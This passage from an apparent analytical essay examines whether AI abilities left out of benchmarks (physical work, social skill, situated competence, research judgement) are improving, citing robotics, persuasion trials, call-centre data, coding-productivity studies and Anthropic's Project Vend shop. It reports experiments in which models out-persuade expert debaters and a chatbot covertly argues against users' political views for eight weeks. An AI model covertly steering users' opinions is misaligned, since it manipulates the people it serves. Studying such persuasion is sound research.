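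Some developers are already adding information about touch. Figure's Helix 02 uses sensors in its fingertips and cameras in its palms. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) describes robots that are given the point where they should touch an object instead of an instruction in words, and these robots did better than π0.5 in unfamiliar scenes. This work supports Brooks's view that the kind of data matters as well as the amount, but it also suggests the problem may take less than a decade to solve. A more direct test would be to train the same robot with and without touch sensors and compare the two versions on tasks like lighting a match.

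Critics are right that getting better at set problems doesn't by itself make AI systems competent at physical work. Figure started from a language model for Helix 02 but trained Helix 2.5 from scratch, so none of the newer model's success came from skill with text. Physical Intelligence starts from a model trained on images and text, but still needs a great deal of data about movement. Developers are paying for that data, though, and robots are improving.

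### When is physical skill a bottleneck?

Dingel and Neiman estimated in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020) that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home. These jobs include software development and most AI research. AI could in principle do work of this kind without a robot body, though many of the jobs need social competence or judgement.

In other jobs, AI could work out what to do while a person does the manual work. Warehouse software already directs workers to the right shelf and item. A more capable system could follow a repair through a phone camera and explain each step, so that a new employee could do work that now requires an experienced one. For someone who already knows the job, the time spent on manual work limits the gain. If a technician spends 40% of a repair diagnosing the fault, perfect and instant advice would make the repair only about 1.7 times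 as fast (1 divided by 0.6).

Advice also can't replace practice. Dreyfus's driving instructor could tell a novice when to change gear but couldn't put the sound of the engine into words. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested AI advice in a randomised trial with 153 beginners. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed a full series of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Beginners with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Today's models are much stronger, so the result may already be out of date, but it still shows that good advice doesn't automatically make beginners skilled at laboratory work.

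Physical work is most likely to be a bottleneck where manual tasks take up most of the time and skilled workers are scarce. In construction, for example, AI can improve the design and the schedule, but people still have to lay the pipes and fit the windows, and every site is different. Personal care is similar, with the added risk of hurting someone.

Laboratory work is limited by both manual skill and the time experiments take. Machines can run standard experiments in large numbers, but unusual ones often need a skilled technician. Better robots would remove that need, but they wouldn't make cells grow faster or shorten a trial that follows patients for five years.

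In chip making, machines already do most of the routine handling, and AI can help design chips and find faults. But technicians have to install and repair the machines, and construction workers have to build the factories, which takes years. Even in a finished factory, a wafer typically spends about three months going through hundreds of steps. These delays could slow AI development, because developers need more chips to train and run larger models.

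## Are social skills a bottleneck?

Moravec placed social interaction among the last abilities that computers would master, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in October 2023 that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence (quoted in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). Both could be right, because social competence covers inferring what people think and feel, persuading them, negotiating, working in a team, and keeping people's trust over time. Researchers have mostly tested the abilities that fit into a short conversation.

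### What social skill is worth among people

*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) reports a study of 699 people who worked in groups of two to five. Each group did varied tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, but a group's success had little to do with the average intelligence of its members or that of its cleverest member. Groups did better if their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of eyes and if nobody dominated the conversation. On this evidence, adding a brilliant problem-solver with poor social skills to a team might not help it much.

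Bates and Gupta (2017) got a very different result in *Smart groups of smart people*. In three studies with 312 people, members' own IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and taking turns made no detectable difference. Woolley and other researchers then pooled 22 studies covering 1,356 groups in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl et al., 2021) and found that how a group worked together predicted its performance better than its members' individual skill did. The dispute is about how much social skill adds once a group has able members, which forecasters would also want to know about AI.

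In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, the economist David Deming (2017) found that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the US labour force between 1980 and 2012, while jobs requiring mathematics but little social interaction shrank by 3.3 points. The wage return to social skills was also much greater in the 2000s than in the 1980s and 1990s. His measures of social skills were rough, though. For the older workers, he used how sociable they said they were and whether they had joined clubs and sports teams at school, which could partly reflect confidence or family background.

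Deming explains the pattern by specialisation. People do the tasks they are best at and pass the rest to others, and social skill makes this easier by reducing misunderstandings and delays. If this explanation is right, poor social skill would hinder an AI system little in a job it can do entirely by itself, because it has nobody to coordinate with. It would be a much bigger problem in a job where AI does most of the work but has to keep handing parts of it to people. Social skill should therefore matter most during the years when AI can do some of a job but not all of it.

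### Reading minds and emotions

Language models already outscore the average person on tests of emotional intelligence. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025), six models averaged 81% on five standard tests, while people had averaged 56% in the studies that originally validated them. ChatGPT-4's ability to write new test questions is more impressive, because the models might have seen the original tests in training. Its questions were about as difficult as the originals for the 467 participants.

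But each question describes the situation in a few words, so its writer has already picked out the details that matter. The tests don't show whether a model would notice that a regular customer has stopped chatting, or know whether to mention it.

In psychology, "theory of mind" is the ability to work out what other people believe and want. In the usual test, one character moves an object while another is out of the room, and the test-taker must say where the absent character will look for it. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers have since designed new kinds of test to measure this ability in models more reliably.

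### Persuading strangers

The best evidence on any social skill comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which tested leading models against skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

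Randomly chosen members of the public could win £10, while the other human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters included four world champions and chose the issues themselves. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
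|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

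AI's advantage came mainly from the amount of information it could supply. The models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the models and shortened their messages to match the debaters, the models were only as persuasive as the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

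Supplying facts quickly is arguably closer to problem-solving than to social skill, but even the slowed-down models equalled some of the best debaters in the world, and participants rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers. These were general-purpose models following written instructions, not systems built for persuasion. Tadepalli describes a review of seven studies in which earlier models were only about as persuasive as ordinary people. Persuasion seems to have improved along with general ability, which counts against the boldest claim in this debate, that abilities missing from benchmarks won't improve with the measured ones.

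The effects had mostly worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

### Getting people to listen

Participants in these experiments had agreed to spend time discussing the subject, which few people do in ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a more natural test in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

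Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The covert chatbot could argue only when the user raised the policy, so its smaller effect doesn't mean it argued badly. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with compulsory conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to argue about politics.

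Simon (2026), who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, likewise calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and attention the difficult one in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. AI makes the arguments almost free, but the total cost falls by only a quarter to a half because reaching voters is the bottleneck.

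Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections and found very few. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because many things affect an election and an advertisement isn't a conversation. One campaign provided better evidence by using chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the voters replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is two or three people in every thousand targeted. But without a response rate for human texters, we can't tell whether the chatbots were worse than humans at getting attention.

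Tadepalli takes the gap between experiments and elections as a warning that progress on checkable tasks may not carry over to vaguer ones. The evidence fits the simpler explanation that models are very good at arguing but most people don't want anyone, human or AI, to argue with them.

### Negotiating and working in a team

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compares agents' results with those of people in earlier studies of the same tasks. In negotiations, the models found the best available deal more often than people did. In another task, teammates had to pool what they knew to work out which driver had caused a car crash. All of the leading models and 93% of the human groups chose the right driver, but only five of the seven open-weight models (which anyone can download) did. The human studies were small, and their instructions and incentives didn't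 fully match the models'.

The models did much worse when they had to solve a problem caused by a teammate. The paper attributes the gap between models and good human teammates to this weakness rather than to a lack of ability at the task itself. Managers spend a good part of their time on such problems. A colleague may withhold information, or agree to a plan and then ignore it, and a manager who can't handle that won't achieve much, even if they are good at the rest of the job.

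*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) summarises several earlier studies that found a related weakness in negotiation. In one, models were more inclined than people to reach agreement, which increased the total gains but divided them less equally. In another, pretending to be desperate improved an agent's payoff by 20%. GPT-4 also reached far fewer deals when greedy or hostile agents took part.

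The paper's system avoids the problem by having a conventional program calculate every offer with fixed rules, while the language model only puts the offers into words. This is a sensible way to negotiate a freight rate, and it shows that developers can sometimes work around a missing skill. This approach would be much harder to apply to a dispute between two colleagues, where nobody can write down the acceptable range of outcomes in advance.

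*Agentic Large Language Models* reports that agents working together "cooperate readily but coordinate poorly". They are willing to help but bad at fitting their actions to what the others are doing, like two shop assistants who both rush to fill the same shelf. The survey adds that neither larger models nor the standard ways of improving reasoning reliably help with social strategy.

If this is still true of the newest models, it is the strongest social evidence for the critics' boldest claim. But surveys necessarily rely on older models, and the leading models did better than the open-weight ones on the car-crash task, though one task can't settle whether the finding still holds.

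### Trust that takes months to build

None of these studies measured whether people come to rely on an AI system over a long period. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders and participants were strangers, and that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust, such as friends or doctors. Velez and colleagues followed people for eight weeks, but measured their opinions on a policy, not their trust in the chatbot.

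A good test would compare how many clients or suppliers an AI manager and a human manager each keep after a year, and on what terms. Trials in which agents run real shops for weeks or months come closer to this test than any conversation experiment. Forecasters do not yet have a trend to extrapolate for the ability to keep clients and suppliers.

### What has happened to call centres?

Call centres are a good place to look for the effects of AI's social skills, because the work is mostly conversation and companies have a strong reason to automate it. A forum post, *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?*, puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 with a human agent and pennies with an AI agent. Altman said customer support would be "totally gone" (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*).

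Call-centre employment has fallen, but not by much. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that global headcount was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, the latest fall being the steepest, but in none of the 62 quarters before that. Before ChatGPT's release, call-centre employment in middle-income countries had grown in line with other office work. Afterwards it stalled or fell while other office work kept growing, so a general slump is an unlikely explanation.

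Employment in the Philippines, one of the industry's largest centres, seems to contradict this. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites industry figures that contact centres and related business services there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. *GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that South Africa's outsourcing industry added 26,346 jobs serving foreign clients, its best result since 2018.

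The figures can all be correct, because the Philippine total includes business services as well as call centres, and some countries can gain jobs while the world loses them overall. AI may even help move the work abroad. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of an obstacle. Philippine job growth may not last, however. Ammachchi (2026) reports in *The Philippine Paradox* that it is slowing while export revenue keeps rising.

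Employment totals also can't show whether AI is replacing human agents or helping them. The Straits Times cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance raised the number of problems customer-support workers solved per hour by 15%. If every call centre got that improvement and the number of problems stayed the same, they would need 13% fewer workers, more than twice the fall Revelio Labs reports. The fall could therefore have happened without AI handling any calls by itself.

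The figures do count against the prediction that human customer support would quickly disappear. *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?* gives two reasons why it didn't. The technology wasn't good enough, and some companies that dismissed their agents soon rehired them. Customers also strongly preferred to deal with people. A better model would fix the first problem but might not change customers' preference.

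### Skill and standing

A caller who asks for a human may be tired of a chatbot that doesn't understand the problem. The caller may also want somebody who has the authority to give a refund and will answer for it if the money doesn't arrive. In that case the chatbot lacks standing, meaning that people don't accept its right to perform the role. Standing can depend on accountability, legal authority or just people's preference for a human.

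Researchers can separate skill from standing by keeping the words the same and changing who people think wrote them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they came from a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They assumed an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it.

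Knowing a chatbot's purpose may affect people more than knowing it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling participants a chatbot was meant to persuade them, and showing them its instructions, made it less persuasive on all 60 policy issues tested. An AI label had only a small effect. The evidence on bargaining is less clear. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) reports that some studies find people treat AI negotiators much like human ones, while others find important differences.

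These experiments were about opinions and bargains, which people are free to reject. Standing matters more when a decision binds somebody. A model can't sentence a defendant, even if it would explain the sentence more kindly than a judge, because the law gives that power to judges. Company directors have to sign the accounts themselves, even if a model wrote them perfectly.

Still, standing depends partly on skill. A company can let an AI agent give refunds of up to $200 and accept responsibility for its mistakes, and it will be more willing to do so if the agent makes few of them. Some customers who now insist on a human may accept an AI once it works well. Legal requirements are likely to last longer, because changing them takes a political decision. How much they slow economic growth depends on how much work society reserves for people and how easily businesses can reorganise the rest.

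General-purpose models became better than experts at persuasion even though the usual benchmarks didn't include it, so persuasion is a poor example for critics who say that forecasters mistake problem-solving for intelligence. Handling difficult colleagues and keeping a client's trust for a year are better examples, though there is little evidence on the first and almost none on the second. The standing that managers and judges have is relevant to forecasts of how soon AI will replace them, rather than to forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

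## How do agents fare in real jobs compared with tests?

To turn real work into a benchmark task, someone has to write down what the worker needs to know and decide in advance what counts as success. Suppose a client tells a software company that an invoice is wrong. The programmer who investigates may need to know that this client still pays under an old, unwritten agreement. The client might mean that the total is wrong, or only the layout. A colleague may have changed the tax calculation that morning, the finance team may object to the obvious fix, and a careless fix could send bad invoices to thousands of other clients. In the benchmark version, the agent gets a faulty function, a clear description of the fault and a private copy of the code. If it breaks something, the tester starts again with a fresh copy.

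METR has tried to measure how much of the messiness of real work its own tasks leave out. For the March 2025 paper that introduced time horizons, it checked its longer tasks for 16 features of "messy" work, such as surroundings that change while the agent works or mistakes it can't undo. The average task had about three of these features, and none had more than eight. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Among tasks of similar length, agents did worse on the messier ones but improved at about the same rate on both messier and cleaner tasks. That fits the claim that abilities missing from tests will never improve less well than it fits the milder criticism of forecasts, that these abilities will arrive late. However, even the messier tasks in this comparison were fairly tidy.

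### Code that works and code that people accept

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and graded its work in two ways. On average, 38% of the agent's attempts passed automatic tests that the original programmers had written. METR's staff then read 15 of the attempts and judged that none was ready to use, including the four that had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original programmers took to do such a task from scratch.

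A larger comparison followed in METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 changes by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. They also rejected about a third of the human changes that their projects had already accepted, and the figure for AI changes is adjusted for this inconsistency.

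METR doesn't regard this as a limit on what agents can do, because each agent had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a change after hearing the objections. The newest model in the comparison dates from September 2025, so the figure of one half describes older models. Test scores seemed to be rising faster than acceptance by maintainers, but the difference was no longer significant when METR counted only the models that had led the field at release.

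### Two tests that are closer to paid work

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It consists of 240 paid projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as 3D modelling, architecture, video and data analysis. Half had taken the freelancer more than 11 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its result with the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects on which the judges think a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good.

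The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the company's new model of that name and 21.3% for the next-best model in the comparison. No program can mark an architect's drawing or an animation right or wrong, so this rise is good evidence that progress isn't confined to tasks a program can check.

The index still leaves out a lot of what freelancers do. It has no projects that depend on talking to the client or working in a team, the brief never changes halfway through, and mistakes have no consequences. In real work, a client who gave every project to Claude Fable 5.2 would have to find and redo the 59% that fell short, which could take longer than hiring a freelancer for the difficult ones at the start.

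FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, tests whether a maintainer would accept an agent's code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, for which more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects. They spent over 40 hours on each task, much of it setting out the criteria for a solution. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Otherwise, it earns a weighted score that also includes qualities such as readability. Programs check some of the criteria, for example by running the agent's own tests on the original, unrepaired code, where those tests should fail. An AI model judges style.

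In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send every warning in a program through a single new function. It used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The solution failed because a later change to the function might affect only the first line. An automatic test of the program's output would not have caught this, because the program printed exactly the right text.

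Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks in Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% the same month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Cognition has since revised the benchmark twice, and scores on different versions aren't comparable. Version 1.1 gives zero to agents that look up the answer online, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains. On version 2.0, released in October, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

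FrontierCode tests a little situated competence. The agent gets a short request and the project's guidelines, the same context a human contributor gets, and has to work out what this maintainer would want. But maintainers have already chosen a problem worth solving and turned their judgement into a list of requirements. The agent never has to defend a design to someone who dislikes it, or maintain the code for five years.

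### Does AI make programmers more productive?

Programmers have used AI heavily for longer than most workers, so the best field evidence is about them. METR ran two randomised trials (METR, 2026) in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do anyway, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who had adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier.

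The studies measured different things. A commit is a small set of saved changes, a pull request is a larger change that a programmer asks colleagues to review, and a release is a version ready for users.

| Study | Developers | Measure | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | Experienced, open-source | Time per task | 19% longer (2% to 39% longer) |
| METR, from August 2025 | 10 from the first trial | Time per task | 18% shorter (38% shorter to 9% longer) |
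| METR, from August 2025 | 47 new recruits | Time per task | 4% shorter (15% shorter to 9% longer) |
| He and colleagues, to April 2026 | 802 at one company | Pull requests | 46% more |
| Demirer and colleagues, 2022–2026 | Over 100,000 on GitHub | Commits | 180% more |
| Demirer and colleagues, 2022–2026 | Over 100,000 on GitHub | Releases | 30% more |

Part of the disagreement comes from timing, because coding agents were new in early 2025 and improved quickly afterwards. METR's second trial suggests that AI had begun to save time, though both of its results are also consistent with no effect. The trial probably understates the saving, because between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which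 may have put off developers who expected working without AI to slow them down a lot.

The age of the code also seems to matter. He and colleagues found that starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44% in collections of code created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, too little to distinguish from zero. That fits the slowdown METR found early on among developers working on mature projects. Old code may be harder for agents because more of the reasons behind it exist only in people's heads. But the newer code at this company also used more modern technology, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects.

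A short study can also miss gains that take time to appear. Pull requests rose by about 12% when a developer at the company first used AI, and had roughly doubled nine months later. Developers may have been learning to use the tools, but the models were also improving over those months, and productive people may use AI more. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain. He and colleagues estimated the average gain from adoption at between about 14% and 42%, depending on the method, and their figure of 46% is for the heavy use the company had reached by April 2026. They regard the company as close to a best case, because it paid for unlimited use.

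The biggest differences come from what the researchers counted. At the company, total pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month to 44, the doubling management wanted. But the number of human reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of changes. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, while an AI tool reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but that figure wouldn't show problems that build up slowly, such as code that nobody on the staff understands.

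Demirer and colleagues found that the gains shrink at nearly every stage between writing code and releasing software. Developers with the full set of AI tools produced about 17 times as many lines of code as before, 2.8 times as many commits, 1.5 times as many projects and 1.3 times as many releases. They explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with new effort, such as reviewing. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor $A$ and the effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

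$$\big[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\big]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

- $\theta$ is how strongly the stage depends on the one before: 1% more input from that stage raises its output by about $\theta$%.
- $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another in production.

Demirer and colleagues estimate $\sigma$ at 0.25, so $\rho$ is −3 and extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. If $\theta$ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 21%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%.

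This calculation assumes the bottleneck explanation is right, because Demirer and colleagues estimated $\sigma$ from the shrinking gains. Some developers may have used AI to start hobby projects they never meant to release, which would produce a similar pattern even without a shortage of reviewers. Users' attention may also be scarce. More new apps are appearing in most of the four marketplaces Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. Either the extra apps aren't very good or users haven't found them, and the researchers can't tell which.

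These studies mostly concern the effects of AI's abilities, and they broadly fit the bottleneck claim. But the company's switch to AI reviewers shows how a firm can avoid a bottleneck if it is willing to trust the result.

### An AI shopkeeper

Anthropic and Andon Labs have put an AI agent in charge of a real shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase of the experiment, in which an agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small kiosk in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and used the chat service Slack to deal with customers, who were Anthropic employees. People from Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so Claudius had tools for keeping notes on matters such as its balance and expected income.

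The kiosk lost money. Employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a tiny fraction of their value, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Claudius also turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, and once claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Anthropic decided it wouldn't hire Claudius. It partly blamed the model, whose training as a helpful assistant had apparently made it too eager to please customers, but thought better tools and instructions would have prevented many of the mistakes.

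For the second phase, Anthropic replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. It also gave Claudius new tools, including reminders and a way to collect payment before ordering, and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to manage it. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. The business expanded to New York and London and became profitable, but Anthropic concluded that the manager hadn't helped much and might have hindered it.

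An unofficial summary of the second phase, *Project Vend*, attributes most of the improvement to procedures. Claudius had tended to answer customers immediately with a guess. After Anthropic made it look up the price and delivery time first, it quoted higher prices and later delivery dates, but both were more realistic.

Anthropic changed the model, the tools, the instructions and the division of work at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Collecting payment in advance would have protected a weak model as well as a strong one. The checklists are harder to classify. They worked because people had watched the first phase go wrong and knew what Claudius should check, so part of the shop's situated competence came from Anthropic's staff. A human shopkeeper who kept losing money on rush orders would probably have started making such checks without help.

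Procedures did less to stop customers from taking advantage of Claudius, because customers kept thinking of new tricks. In the second phase, an employee got the agents interested in a contract to buy onions at a price fixed months ahead, which US law has banned since 1958. The agents dropped the plan only after someone told them about the law. Today's models are much stronger than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and might not fall for this, but Project Vend doesn't show whether they would.

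### Missing skill or missing context?

One explanation for the gap between tests and jobs is that models lack situated competence, the distinct skill of noticing which facts matter in a workplace and keeping track of them. If so, they would lack it even with full access to the office. The other explanation is that models have the skill but lack the context. In that case, they struggle because they can't see old emails, remember last month or ask a colleague, and an employer could fix all of that.

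Demirer seems closer to the second view. He told MIT Sloan that AI tools can sort out a process as long as it isn't "defined by technical or institutional knowledge". Feedback is also a kind of context, and METR's agents had no feedback when maintainers rejected half of their working code. In Project Vend, new tools gave the agent more context, and the shop did better.

METR's 2025 comparison is the best evidence for a missing skill. METR judged that none of the 18 tasks needed private knowledge, because the developers held their discussions in public and documented their projects well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have learned from the surrounding code that each change needed tests and documentation, but it left them out. METR used a simple agent, and thought that instructions with good examples might have closed some of the gap. But an experienced programmer joining one of these projects would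 have learned its conventions without such instructions.

If earlier models lacked a skill, newer ones appear to be acquiring at least some of it. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored more than twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8 on FrontierCode, whose tasks supply the same context to every model, so better access to context can't explain the difference. The newer model may be better in general, or developers may have trained it specifically to write tidier code, which would give forecasters less reason to expect similar gains in hospitals or shops.

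Memory doesn't clearly fit either explanation. An employer can give an agent unlimited space for notes, as Anthropic did on a small scale, but the agent still has to recognise that a supplier's passing remark is worth writing down. Extra storage could therefore only partly fix the near-total lack of long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2025.

An employer could separate the two explanations with a fairly simple experiment, giving an agent a series of real tasks under three conditions: with only the written request, with access to all the firm's messages and files, and with a two-page briefing that an experienced colleague wrote using only those files. If the agent matched a capable new employee when given full access, it had lacked only context. If it succeeded with the briefing but failed with the files, it had the facts but lacked the skill critics have in mind, which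 is telling which facts matter. If it failed even with the briefing, that would suggest some other weakness, perhaps in carrying out the task itself.

The experiment should also last for months. New employees get better as they learn how a place works, so an agent that matched them in the first week and fell behind by the twelfth would be failing to learn on the job. If agents fall short because they lack context, forecasters' dates for AI's abilities could be right, but its effects would come later, as each firm connected its systems and wrote things down. If agents lack a skill, the dates would be too early for any job that depends on local knowledge. AI laboratories are a good place to test which is missing, since they can run their agents on the newest models and give them access to nearly all of the laboratory's code and records.

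## How well do agents do AI research inside the laboratories?

Forecasts that expect transformative AI within a few years usually assume that AI will soon do AI research. If agents can design better models, and those models make better agents, progress could speed up without more human researchers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might work in practice, with researchers handing whole projects to agents and then judging whether the results have advanced their work. Hardly any AI research needs a robot, and an agent can do much of it without negotiating with anyone. Of the abilities that critics say benchmarks omit, judgement is therefore the most likely to slow the research down, because somebody has to choose questions worth studying and notice when an exciting result is a fluke.

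Assumptions about judgement can move a forecast by more than a year. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how fast models are getting better at choosing experiments, and put the result into a forecasting model from the group behind AI 2027. This moved the median date for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the parts of judgement they didn't measure are improving just as fast.

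### What OpenAI's agents finish by themselves

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), whose first instalment came out in September, has unusually detailed figures on how a laboratory uses its own agents. OpenAI sorted the tasks that researchers had delegated by the estimated time a person would need, and used an AI agent to judge whether each one had succeeded. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. A second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, followed in November with a revised method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents finished without human help:

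| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise doesn't measure improvement in the models alone. Researchers who trust agents more may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also have learned which tasks agents do badly and stopped delegating them, which would exaggerate the improvement.

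In January agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code, but by August they were also doing much more troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. One OpenAI team stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems after attendance fell.

Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, which means running finished models for users. So agents are not simply good at code and bad at everything else. One possible reason for the gap is that monitoring involves looking for similar signs of trouble again and again, while serving code has to work fast and reliably within a very large system. The tasks may also have differed in length.

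Agents still need a lot of supervision on longer tasks. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. Even so, researchers value the agents highly. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep them, the median answer was 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff.

Epoch AI estimated how much agents add to the output of 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' working days produced changes that would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

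Hardly any of the agents' output at OpenAI was high-level planning. People there still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. *rTaste* (2026) cites a METR assessment that found no sign of agents deciding what to study or how to spend the budget at any of four leading laboratories. These findings don't prove that agents would plan research badly. OpenAI measured how much text agents produced, which could understate their planning because a decision about what to study next can be one sentence long. But laboratories would have a strong reason to use agents for planning if they had found any that did it better than their senior staff.

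### How large is the gap between benchmarks and laboratory work?

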